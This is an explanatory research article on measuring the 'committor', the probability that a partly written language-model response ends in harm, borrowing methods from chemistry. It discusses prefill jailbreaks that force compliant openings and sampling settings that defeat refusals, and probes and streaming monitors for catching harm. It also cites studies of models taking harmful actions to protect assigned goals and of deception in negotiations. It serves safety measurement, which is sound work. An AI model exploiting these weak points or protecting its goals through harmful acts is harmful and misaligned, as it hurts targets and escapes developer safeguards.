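# Locating the point of no return in a harmful language model completion

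## What does it mean for a harmful completion to pass a point of no return?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a user's request, it writes a response, also called a completion, one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Developers train these models to decline requests for help with serious harm, but some responses are still harmful. Even in those cases, a refusal may have been much more likely than a harmful response before the model wrote the first word. If so, a harmful response became the more likely outcome at some point during the writing.

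The point of no return is the place in a response after which it will almost certainly end in harm, however the remaining random choices fall. Locating it requires knowing, at each stage of the response, the probability that a response that has reached that stage will end up harmful. Physical chemists call this kind of probability the committor and have long used it to study how molecules change from one form to another.

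### How a model writes a response

A language model builds a response from tokens, which are short words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens, and at each step it computes the probability that each one comes next. A sampling program draws one token at random using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prefix is the user's prompt plus the response so far. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Here each state is a prefix and each move adds one token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a response with probability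 0.36. The possible responses to a prompt form a branching tree, and sampling a response follows a single path through it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose at T = 1 the first token of a refusal has probability 0.95 and the first token of a compliant answer has 0.05. At T = 2 the same scores give 0.81 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 the compliant token's probability drops to about 0.003. At T = 0 the program takes the most probable token every time, which is known as greedy decoding.

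A model can therefore refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts on different runs. At temperature 0 the figure was still about 5 to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the graphics processors and noise in the labelling. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, so the 18 to 28% range probably overstates how often these models switch between refusing and complying when a request involves grave harm.

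Higher temperatures make the wavering worse. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that sampling at T = 2 kept on average 91.9% of the refusals that seven models gave under greedy decoding. When they drew ten samples per prompt, between 14.5 and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. (Their prompts included harmless requests, so not every lost refusal was a harm.)

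A single refusal is thus weak evidence about the rest of the tree. Under greedy decoding, the four models that Kapoor and colleagues tested gave no harmful response to any of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then followed the most likely branches and added up the probability of those that ended in a harmful response. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211, about fifty times as much, for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

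### Refusals, judges, prefills and probes

After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, often using human preferences between pairs of responses. This refusal training makes the model very likely to begin its response to a harmful request with words such as "I can't help with that". Compliant responses become less likely but usually remain possible.

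Counting harmful endings requires a judge, which is a model or a rule that labels a finished response as harmful or not. Any probability of harm therefore depends on the judge used. Larsen had two language models apply the same rubric (refusal, partial answer, compliance), and they agreed on 89.1% of the labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with changing verdicts was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Judges disagree partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, reports that public benchmarks follow inconsistent policies, and it adds a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ.

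In prefilling, someone other than the model writes the start of the response, and the model continues from there. Attackers use it to force a compliant opening, and researchers can use it to hold a prefix fixed and measure what tends to follow. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, forced each of the 100 most likely first tokens and sampled 100 continuations from each. They used the share of harmful continuations as the risk score for that token in that context.

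As a model computes the next token, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect one property from those numbers, such as whether the response is turning unsafe. A streaming monitor scores a response as the model writes it and can cut it off. Some monitors run a probe on the hidden states, and others use a separate model to read the text.

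### The committor in chemistry

Many molecules have two stable shapes and spend nearly all their time in one or the other. Protein folding is the textbook case. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (Zhu, Trizio and colleagues, 2025) explains that folding often takes milliseconds or longer, while a simulation must advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about a trillion steps. Most of those steps are spent waiting for the molecule to change shape, and the change itself is brief.

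Chemists wanted a way to tell how far along the crossing any arrangement of atoms is. The distance between the atoms is not always enough to tell. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulations of a sodium ion and a chloride ion separating in water. Besides the distance between the ions, the density of water between them and the number of water molecules bridging them also mattered a great deal. Two pairs of ions at the same distance can therefore have different chances of separating.

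The committor avoids the problem by measuring the outcome directly. For a reaction with two stable states, the reactant A and the product B, the committor of an arrangement of atoms is the probability that a simulation started from it reaches B before A. Researchers can estimate it by starting many short simulations from that arrangement, each with random velocities drawn from the distribution for the given temperature, and running each until it reaches A or B. If 70 out of 100 reach B first, the estimate is 0.7. The committor is near 0 close to A and near 1 close to B. The physical chemist Lars Onsager introduced it as a "splitting probability" for pairs of ions that may recombine, according to *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016).

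The transition state is the set of arrangements whose committor is one half. A reaction coordinate is a simple measurable quantity that follows the committor closely enough to stand in for it, and chemists look for one because the committor itself takes so much computation. Breebaart and three co-authors (2025) call the committor the ideal reaction coordinate, while noting that researchers long thought it intractable to compute for complex systems. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) lists the reaction rate and the average duration of a crossing among the things that chemists can calculate once they have the committor. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* disputes that the committor is the perfect reaction coordinate, but proposes an alternative that should be nearly equivalent to it in some cases.

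The transition state and the point of no return are different, though popular accounts often confuse them. On the committor's definition, the transition state is the surface where the committor equals one half, so half of the simulations that start there fall back. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) warns that this value does not imply that every crossing of the surface reaches the product. On this definition, MIT's news article *New model predicts a chemical reaction’s point of no return* (2025) is wrong to describe the transition state as the point from which a reaction has to go forward. A point of no return needs a much higher value, which somebody has to choose. For text, a workable convention is the earliest prefix after which the probability of a harmful ending stays above a stated level such as 0.95. A prefix with a probability near one half is a transition prefix, from which the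 response can still easily go either way.

To apply the idea to language, we replace the arrangement of atoms with a prefix, the short simulation with a rollout (one continuation sampled from a fixed prefix to the end of the response), and the two stable states with the judge's two labels. The committor of a prefix, written q, is then the probability that the finished response is harmful, given the model, the sampling settings, the developer's standing instructions and any safeguard acting on the output. These make up the continuation policy, and changing any of them can change q. A molecule can return to an earlier arrangement, but in ordinary generation a token stays once the model has written it. A response that is likely to end up harmful can therefore change course only through later tokens, for example if the model breaks off and declines.

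### Commitment, harmful onset and detection

Three moments in a harmful response are easy to confuse. Commitment is the moment when a harmful ending becomes nearly certain. Harmful onset is the moment when the text itself first becomes harmful. Detection is the moment when a monitor flags the response.

Suppose a user asks for a letter that will frighten a former colleague, Sam, into silence about an audit, and the model complies. The table traces one such response, with the threat left out. The numbers are invented, and the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 0.80.

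| Latest words of the response | q | Text harmful so far? | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.10 | no | 0.15 |
| "Sure," | 0.55 | no | 0.15 |
| "here is the letter." | 0.96 | no | 0.30 |
| "Dear Sam, I hope the new job is going well." | 0.97 | no | 0.25 |
| "If you mention the audit to anyone," and a threat | 1.00 | yes | 0.60 |
| A second sentence that spells the threat out | 1.00 | yes | 0.90 |

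Commitment comes at "here is the letter", when a reader who saw only the response would find nothing wrong with it. Onset comes two rows later, and detection one row after that. The word "Sure" raises q from 0.10 to 0.55. This is a commitment jump, a large change in q from one added token or sentence, but the response is still close to even odds and well short of the point of no return.

The order can vary. A probe may flag a response before any harmful word appears, or even before commitment, in which case it will sometimes stop a response that would have ended in a refusal. Onset can also come before commitment if the judge rates the response as a whole and does not count an early lapse that is later retracted. If the judge counts any harmful sentence, q equals 1 as soon as one appears, so commitment can never come later than onset.

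A harmful ending can become more likely while the text is still safe. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team marked onset by splitting responses into sentences and having a language model label each growing prefix until one was unsafe. In a separate experiment, the team took 500 prefixes from before any unsafe content and sampled eight rollouts from each. About 12% of all the rollouts ended unsafe. The rate was about 2% for the prefixes that a probe on the hidden states scored lowest and 43% for those it scored highest, although all of them read as safe. Even the riskiest group stayed below one half on average, so the result shows q rising before onset but does not show a completed commitment. The team also observed that most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start, so the gap between commitment and onset may be only a few tokens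 in ordinary cases.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes a related separation for models that take actions, splitting the process into a choice, harmful or refusing, and the action that follows. The probability of harm is the probability of the harmful choice times the probability of a harmful action after it, plus the corresponding product for the refusing choice. The second product can be above zero because a model can choose to refuse and still take the harmful action. It would be zero if the choice always determined the action.

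Risk can also become easier to detect as the outcome becomes harder to change. *REACT* (2026) reports on a probe that estimated risk from the early tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a risky case above a safe one, rose from 0.648 on the prompt alone to 0.750 at the fourth token. Meanwhile, the benefit of a single fixed edit to the hidden states fell from 55 points at the first token to 27 at the fourth, and to around 10 by the sixth to eighth.

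### An analysis still in parts

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done all three steps of the analysis on harmful completions: estimating q along many responses, finding where each one commits, and testing which internal signals follow q closely enough to serve as reaction coordinates. The evidence comes from studies that did part of this. Kapoor and colleagues computed the probability of harm from the prompt onward, over a pruned tree. Zhou and Wang measured it after a single forced token. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the developers of Qwen3Guard went through responses token by token and used the share of unsafe rollouts from each prefix, which is an estimate of q, to make training labels for their streaming monitor.

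*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) is the nearest thing to a full study. They fixed sentence prefixes in the written-out reasoning of four models, sampled 50 continuations from each prefix, and looked for sentences that changed the probability of the outcome by more than 0.3. They also trained classifiers to predict those sentences from the models' internal activity. The outcome they studied was deception in games and sales negotiations, which were designed so that the facts of the scenario determine the label and no judge is needed. Whether a harmful answer to a harmful request reaches a point of no return in the same way is a separate question, although they suggest that their method would extend to unsafe plans.

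Interest in the chemical version is also growing among researchers who study AI models of molecules. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (November 2026), a paper on AI systems that predict the structures of molecular complexes, likewise only proposes estimating committors for diffusion models, which produce a structure by removing noise step by step. The committor would give the probability that a half-finished structure ends in a particular state.

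## How is the committor defined for text written token by token?

Defining a committor requires a set of states, two end regions, and a rule for moving from one state to the next. For molecules, *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues, 2026) sets the committor to exactly 0 throughout the reactant region and exactly 1 throughout the product region. For text, finished responses replace those regions.

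### States, endings and q

The state s is the prefix. A response finishes when the model writes a special end token or when it reaches a length limit. The judge then labels it harmful or safe, which divides all finished responses into two end sets, H (harmful) and S (safe). The continuation policy, π, supplies the rule for moving between states. The committor is

q(s) = P(the finished response is in H | the response has reached s and π writes the rest).

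For a finished response, q is 1 if the label puts the response in H and 0 otherwise. A response finishes only once, so the chemists' condition "reaches B before A" reduces to "ends in H".

A response can also be allowed to enter the harmful set before it finishes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) requires that a harmful prefix stay harmful whatever follows, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle cannot undo the collision. A judge that labels a response harmful if any sentence in it is harmful meets this condition, but one that rates the response as a whole may not. Labelling only finished responses works with both kinds of judge.

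Kapoor and colleagues come close to computing q at the prompt, but their tree is only eight tokens deep in their main setting, and the judge labels these eight-token openings instead of finished responses. The tree keeps at most two next tokens at each prefix, so it has at most 256 leaves. They assign all the discarded probability to a third state, "unknown", so their total is a lower bound on the probability that an eight-token opening looks harmful. This total is only a proxy for q, but a fairly good one. Across 540 combinations of request and wording for each model, the total's rank correlation with the share of harmful responses among 100 full samples was between 0.53 and 0.73.

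### The one-step equation

From an unfinished prefix s, the model writes exactly one next token. Every harmful response that passes through s must therefore pass through exactly one of the longer prefixes s + v, where v is the next token. Adding up over the possible tokens gives

q(s) = Σ p(v | s) · q(s + v).

So q at a prefix is the average of q over the next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the tree is small enough to write out, one can label its leaves 0 or 1 and apply the equation backwards to the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues do this in a single pass.

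Suppose the model has only two choices at each step as it answers the earlier request for a threatening letter to Sam. The probabilities here are invented. The model opens with "I" (probability 0.90) or "Sure," (0.10). After "I" it writes "can't" (0.95) or "can" (0.05). After "Sure," it writes "here is the letter." (0.50) or "but I'll keep it polite." (0.50). A last step finishes the response, either harmfully or safely.

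| Prefix after two steps | Probability of reaching it | q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| "I can" | 0.045 | 0.81 | 0.036 |
| "Sure, here is the letter." | 0.050 | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| "Sure, but I'll keep it polite." | 0.050 | 0.14 | 0.007 |

Working backwards, we get q = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05 after "I" and q = 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.55 after "Sure,". At the prompt, q is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.10, which is also the sum of the last column. Almost half of the harm (0.045 out of 0.10) comes from completions that start with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, because the model opens that way nine times out of ten, even though the risk after "I" is small.

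Zhou and Wang carried out the first step of this calculation on real models. For unmodified harmful requests to Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, the unweighted average of the risk over the 100 likeliest first tokens was 0.142. Weighting each token by its probability lowered the average to 0.035, because the model puts most of its probability on the safer openings. Even when q is low at the prompt, one unlikely token can make it high. Among prompts whose likeliest first token led to no harmful response in the samples, 68% had at least one other first token with a risk of one half or more.

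The same arithmetic works when a step is a decision rather than a single word. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* inserted a model's choice for it and recorded what it did next. The paper estimated that the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after a harmful choice and 3.4% of the time after a refusing one. If w is the probability that the model makes the harmful choice by itself, the one-step equation gives the probability of harm as 0.981w + 0.034(1 − w), or 0.034 + 0.947w. At w = 0.5, this is 0.51.

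### Is a refusal an absorbing state?

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, solve the one-step equation for all states at once. They mark some states as harmful and compute the probability of ever reaching one. Let the matrix Q hold the transition probabilities among states that are not harmful but can still lead to harm, and let R hold the probabilities of moving from those states into harmful ones. Writing **1** for a column of ones, the one-step equation becomes q = Qq + R**1**, and its solution is

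q = (I − Q)⁻¹ R**1**.

The inverse (I − Q)⁻¹ equals I + Q + Q² + …, which counts the expected visits to each state. Multiplying it by R**1** gives the probability of eventually entering a harmful state. If the starting state is random, the overall probability is the average of q weighted by the starting probabilities.

When the states are prefixes, the sum is finite. Every step makes the prefix longer, so powers of Q beyond the length limit are zero, and the formula amounts to working backwards through the tree. The matrix is too large to write down, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 4 × 10³⁷ different eight-token continuations. The formula is useful when one groups many prefixes into a few states, such as "refusing".

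Kao and colleagues use it to ask how far into a response safety training should reach. Their "safety depth" is the position at which a training response refuses. They assume that refusal is an absorbing state, so a response that enters it never leaves. They try to justify something close to this with a theorem that enough rounds of fine-tuning towards refusal should bring the probability of leaving below any chosen δ. In their worked example, the refusing state starts with a 0.7 probability of staying put, and 65 rounds are supposed to raise that to at least 0.99. But the sum in their proof raises it to about 1.5, which is not a valid probability. They acknowledge that long training overshoots and rescale the matrix in their numerical experiments, so the theorem holds only if the matrix is rescaled.

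Even if δ is small, the chance of harm can be substantial, because a response can leave a refusal at any token. Suppose that at each token a refusal ends with probability e and turns harmful with probability δ. With a single refusing state, Q is 1 − e − δ and R is δ, so the formula gives q = δ/(e + δ). If δ is 0.01, q is 17% when e is 0.05 and 2% when e is 0.5, so much of a refusal's safety may come from its being short.

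The paper's experiments leave the assumption largely untested. The researchers tracked exits from refusal only in an artificial four-state chain, where the chance of leaving refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 rounds. For real models of up to 2 billion parameters, they had a judge score the finished responses. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.42 after training with refusals at the start of the response, 0.46 with refusals placed deeper, and 0.61 with a scheme that rotated the order of the phrases. These scores do not measure how often a response turned harmful after a refusal had begun.

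The 3.4% rate of harmful actions after an inserted refusing choice is more direct evidence. Refusal was nearly absorbing in that setting, but the rate could be different after a refusal that the model generated itself.

### No expected change from one token to the next

The one-step equation makes q a martingale along a response, which means that the expected value of q after the next token, given the tokens so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. In the tree, "Sure," raises q by 0.45 with probability 0.10, and "I" lowers it by 0.05 with probability 0.90, so the expected change is zero.

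Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026), in *Just on Time*, apply the same principle to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in positions in any order. This requires assuming that the model's predictions match the true probabilities. The property holds exactly for q because the policy that writes the response also defines q. A probe's estimate of q, however, can drift if the probe is badly calibrated.

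Researchers can check any measurement of the committor q by averaging it over many sampled responses to one prompt, counting each finished response at its final value of 0 or 1. The average should be the same at every length. If it rises with length, they may have run their rollouts under a different policy from the one that generated the responses, or their estimates may be biased.

The check fails if researchers keep only the responses that turned out harmful. In the tree, 55% of the harmful responses began with "Sure,", and the average q of the harmful responses rises from 0.10 to 0.325 after one step. For any model, the average curve for harmful responses must rise from the prompt's q to 1, so the curve can only show when the rise happens.

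The size of the changes is also limited. Write q₀ for the value at the prompt and Δ for the change at a step. Since Δ averages to zero, the expected value of (q + Δ)² is q² plus the expected value of Δ². Each step therefore adds its expected squared change to the expected value of q². At the end q is 0 or 1, so q² equals q, and its expected value is q₀. The total added over the response is

E[ΣΔ²] = q₀ − q₀² = q₀(1 − q₀).

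*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves the general form of this result. If a person updates their beliefs correctly, the expected movement of those beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

For the letter to Sam, the uncertainty about the ending, q₀(1 − q₀), is 0.09. The first word accounts for 0.0225 of this, or a quarter, the second step for 0.0442, or about half, and the last step for 0.0233, or about a quarter. The same sum on a real model would show how much of the uncertainty each position resolves, without requiring a threshold. Errors in the estimates of q would inflate the sum.

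The total also limits how common large jumps can be. A jump of 0.3, the size that Merrill and Srivastava looked for, adds 0.09 to it. A prompt with q₀ = 0.10 can therefore average at most one such jump per response. If q₀ is 0.01, at most about one response in nine can contain such a jump.

Measuring the committor q is different from measuring how unsure the model is about its next token. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies a different martingale, the running total of the differences between the tokens drawn and the model's predictions. Its expected squared size is the expected sum of 1 − p over the tokens written, where p is the probability the model gave each one. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.5 to that sum whether the choice was between "Dear" and "Hello" or between complying and refusing, but only the second choice is likely to change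 q.

### How often a response turns back

Suppose a response has reached a prefix with q above one half. How likely is it that q will ever fall back to one half or below? The probability of a safe ending, 1 − q, is also a martingale, and it is never negative. Imagine stopping the response at the first moment when 1 − q reaches one half, or at the end if that never happens. The expected value at the stopping point is still the present 1 − q, and the responses that fell back contribute at least one half each. Therefore

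P(q ever falls back to one half) ≤ 2(1 − q).

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Kohut and colleagues illustrate with a gambler who holds $1 in a fair game and has at most a 1 in 45 chance of ever reaching $45. The chance of falling back is also at least 1 − q, because q must drop to 0 in every response that ends safely. The chance is therefore between 5 and 10% at q = 0.95, and between 1 and 2% at q = 0.99. At q = 0.75 it could be as high as 50%, so that value is too low to mark a point of no return.

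The same argument covers other levels. If the committor is now q, the chance that it ever falls to a lower level b is at most (1 − q)/(1 − b). Anyone who calls a prefix a point of no return can therefore define "return" as a fall to b and bound its probability. The bound holds only while the same policy continues the text.

### Three definitions on one curve

Researchers could put the point of no return in at least three places: where q first crosses one half, where it makes its largest jump, or where it rises above a high threshold for the last time. Here is an invented response of nine tokens that ends in harm.

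| Tokens written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first crossing comes at token 2, the largest jump at token 4, and the last entry above 0.95 at token 7.

The first crossing is the closest to the chemists' transition state. In *From Atoms to Dynamics*, Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the transition of a small protein called Trp-cage by collecting the structures with a committor between 0.45 and 0.55. A response's committor can jump over that band in a single token, in which case the response has no transition prefix. Even a response that has one can still turn back, as happens at token 3, where a safe ending is again more likely.

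The largest jump identifies the token that raised q the most. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses a similar definition for mathematical reasoning, where a "cliff token" lowers the probability of a correct answer by more than a margin for sampling noise. But a rise from 0.01 to 0.45 might be the largest in a response and still leave a safe ending more likely. The location of the largest jump also depends on whether q is measured after each token or each phrase. If the phrases are tokens 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–9, q rises by 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. The largest jump is then in the first phrase, although the token with the largest jump is in the second.

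The convention introduced earlier, which uses the last time q rises above a high level, has two drawbacks. First, the answer depends on the level chosen. It would be token 5 with a level of 0.85 and token 8 with 0.98. Second, the last entry above the level can be identified only in hindsight. When q reached 0.96 at token 5, nothing showed that it would dip to 0.90 one token later. Even at token 7, with q at 0.97, the chance of a later fall to 0.95 could be as high as 60%. A system that has to act while the model is writing can only use the first entry, at token 5, and the martingale bound, by which the chance of q falling back to one half is no more than 8%.

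### What differs from molecules

Two-way shooting, a method chemists use, has no counterpart for text. They run two simulations from the same arrangement with opposite starting velocities, reverse one of them in time, and join the two into one path. Töpfer and colleagues note that the joined path connects reactant to product with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest when the committor q is one half. The method depends on the physics working the same way forwards and backwards in time. A language model only writes forwards, and a prefix has just one past, so rollouts can explore only what comes after the prefix.

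A model usually keeps the tokens it has written, but some systems revise them. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a sampler that goes back and replaces earlier tokens. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes a safeguard that can return a response to an earlier step, draw several new candidates and keep the safest. The committor still exists for such systems, but the state has to include anything else that affects the next step, such as the number of retries left. For a diffusion model, the state is the set of positions already filled in, which need not be at the beginning. *HiLo-RD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a diffusion model that cannot change a token once it has fixed it. The model sometimes fixed part of its final answer before it had filled in the reasoning, so an early commitment can be to text at the end of the response. On 155 mathematics problems that the model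 got wrong with a short response window and right with a longer one, making it wait before fixing the end of the response let it solve 43% within the short window, compared with 30% for a comparable change to the order.

The more important difference for harmful text is that q depends on the policy as well as the words. A molecule's committor similarly depends on temperature, but a developer can change a language model's settings at will. The next table applies four sampling rules to the tree for the letter to Sam, treating each step as one draw. The top-p rule keeps only the most likely options, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p.

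| Sampling rule | q at the prompt | q after "Sure, here is the letter." |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The same five words take the response past the 0.95 level at temperature 1 but not at temperature 2. A higher temperature makes unlikely choices more likely, which raises the chance of harm from the prompt but lowers it from the committed prefix. Real models can be just as sensitive to temperature. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0, though finding none does not show that q was zero. A reported value of q therefore has to include the settings used to obtain it. Zhou and Wang report the model version, the prompt template, temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95, a limit of 384 new tokens, and the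 judge.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case because each prompt has a single response, so q is 0 or 1 before the model writes anything and never changes. The squared changes add up to zero, which matches the formula when q₀ is 0 or 1. If the response is harmful, the point of no return is the prompt itself, so there is no reason to look for it among the response's tokens. One can still force different openings and see which ones change the outcome. When verdicts vary even at temperature 0, as Larsen found, q may still lie strictly between 0 and 1.

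### Responses that fit neither ending

The definition assumes that every response finishes and that the judge can label it harmful or safe. Some responses reach the length limit before they finish. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) calls such a response "right-censored", a term from statistics, because the text stops before its natural ending is known. A judge may also fail to return a usable label.

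The cleanest solution is to add a third end set, U, for unresolved responses. Each prefix then has three probabilities, one for each end set, that add up to 1, and each is a martingale. Suppose that out of 100 rollouts, 60 are harmful, 20 are safe and 20 are unresolved. The estimate of q is 0.60, but it would have been between 0.60 and 0.80 if every response had finished and received a label. Leaving out the unresolved rollouts gives 60 out of 80, or 0.75. This estimates the probability of harm given that the response resolves, which can drift from token to token if some prefixes lead to unresolved responses more often than others. Zhou and Wang leave out rollouts without a valid label, but they record how many there were.

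A judge can account for partial compliance by scoring each response between 0 and 1. A model might, for example, give half of the requested instructions or write a threat too vague to frighten anyone. The expected final score given a prefix is again a martingale, and the bound on falling back still holds. Let q₀ now be the expected score at the prompt. The expected squared changes add up to the variance of the final score, which is smaller than q₀(1 − q₀) whenever intermediate scores occur.

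A single score can still conflate different properties of a response. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier work that separates whether a response violated a safeguard, whether it had enough substance to be useful, and whether its harmful content was accurate. Each could have its own committor. Whether a response will violate the safeguard might be settled within its first few words, while the accuracy of its content remains undetermined until much later.

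## How is that probability measured, and at what cost?

Researchers estimate the committor by sampling, as chemists do, because there are far too many possible responses to add up their probabilities one by one.

### Counting the endings

Estimating q starts with cutting a finished response after some token. The model receives the prompt and the text up to the cut, then completes the response N times, with fresh random draws and the same continuation policy as before. The judge labels each rollout, and the fraction labeled harmful is the estimate of q. Repeating this at different cuts along the response gives a curve of q.

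Each rollout is like a coin toss that comes up "harmful" with probability q. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore √(q(1 − q)/N) for N rollouts. It is largest at q = 0.5, where 50 rollouts give a standard error of about 0.07. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so if 50 rollouts give an estimate of 0.50, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

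The formula fails when none or all of the rollouts are harmful. It then gives an error of zero, even though 50 safe endings don't prove that harm is impossible. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which remains valid in these cases. When none of N rollouts is harmful, its 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/N), which is 0.07 for N = 50. By symmetry, when all 50 are harmful, the lower limit is 0.93. Raising that limit above 0.95 takes 72 harmful rollouts in a row, so 50 rollouts at a prefix can show that q is somewhere near one half but not that it is above 0.95.

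### Telling a jump from noise

A commitment jump is the difference between two noisy estimates. With 50 rollouts on each side and q near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10. Where q does not change, the estimates will still differ by more than 0.2 at about 5% of steps, which gives about five false jumps in a 100-step response. They will differ by more than 0.3 at only about 0.3% of steps, so Merrill and Srivastava's threshold of 0.3 removes nearly all the false jumps. When q is near 0.1, the noise is smaller, and a jump of 0.2 can be distinguished from it.

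Searching for the largest jump in q overstates its size. If q stays at 0.5 for 100 steps, noise alone will typically produce a largest measured rise of about 0.25. Real jumps are also overstated when a study reports only changes above a threshold. Suppose a token raises q by 0.25 and the threshold is 0.3. The token passes about three times in ten, and when it does, its measured jump averages 0.36, because the noise that helped it pass is also included in the estimate.

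The remedy is to use the first set of rollouts only to choose the location, then draw a new set from the prefixes on either side of it and estimate the jump from those alone. Because the new rollouts weren't used to choose the location, their sampling errors are as likely to shrink the estimated jump as to enlarge it. Only two prefixes need new rollouts, so it is practical to draw many for each. With 400 per prefix, the standard error of the jump falls to about 0.035.

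Noise distorts the sum of squared changes even more. The expected sum for an exact curve is at most 0.25, but with 50 rollouts per prefix and q near one half, noise adds about 0.01 at every step, or 1.0 over 100 steps. Fresh rollouts help here as well, if a researcher uses them to measure the curve a second time and multiplies each change in one curve by the change at the same step in the other. Because the two measurements are independent, the errors average out to zero and the squared change remains.

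### Measuring fewer prefixes

Measuring a full curve takes a lot of compute. Sampling 50 rollouts at every prefix of a 200-token response takes 10,000 rollouts. Each rollout has about 100 tokens left to generate on average, so the total is about a million tokens. Zhou and Wang's design also takes 10,000 rollouts per prompt, but it covers only the first token.

Binary search reduces the number of prefixes that need measuring. To find where q crosses 0.5, the search starts at the middle of the response and continues in the first half if q is above 0.5 there, or in the second half otherwise. A 200-token response takes eight measurements, which at 50 rollouts each is 400 rollouts instead of 10,000. The method assumes that the curve crosses the level only once. The earlier nine-token curve rises above 0.95 at token 5 and again at token 7, so a search for 0.95 ends at token 7 if it starts at token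 4, but at token 5 if it starts there. Noise can also cause errors, because the search never returns to a half it has ruled out. At a prefix where q is 0.55, an estimate from 50 rollouts falls on the wrong side of 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

The other approach is to measure the whole curve roughly and fit a statistical model to it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that a single "forking token" can send a response to a different outcome. For each question, they took one response from GPT-3.5, considered up to ten alternative tokens at each position, and kept those with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations for each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. They weighted the alternatives by their probabilities, as the one-step equation requires. Each response took about a million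 tokens, or $2, to analyse, so they used only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

Two choices in this design would need changing for harmful completions. The 5% cut-off could exclude much of the risk. For example, a token with probability 0.04 that leads to harm 90% of the time adds 0.036 to q, about as much as the average risk that Zhou and Wang found for unmodified requests to Gemma 4. The design, as described, also weights each sampled continuation by its own probability. An estimate of q should not do this, because likely continuations already appear more often in the sample.

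The 2024 study used a change-point model to separate forks from noise. The model divides the curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and compares the evidence for at least one break with the evidence for none. The share of responses with a break ranged from 0% on a coin-flipping puzzle to 63% on joining the last letters of names, with 7% for short stories. In one trivia answer, the correct actress was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the language model wrote another actress's name and the distribution became concentrated on her. The study fitted the change-point model to the distance from the starting distribution, which can hide the direction of a change. Converting to a distance is unnecessary for harm, because q is already a single number.

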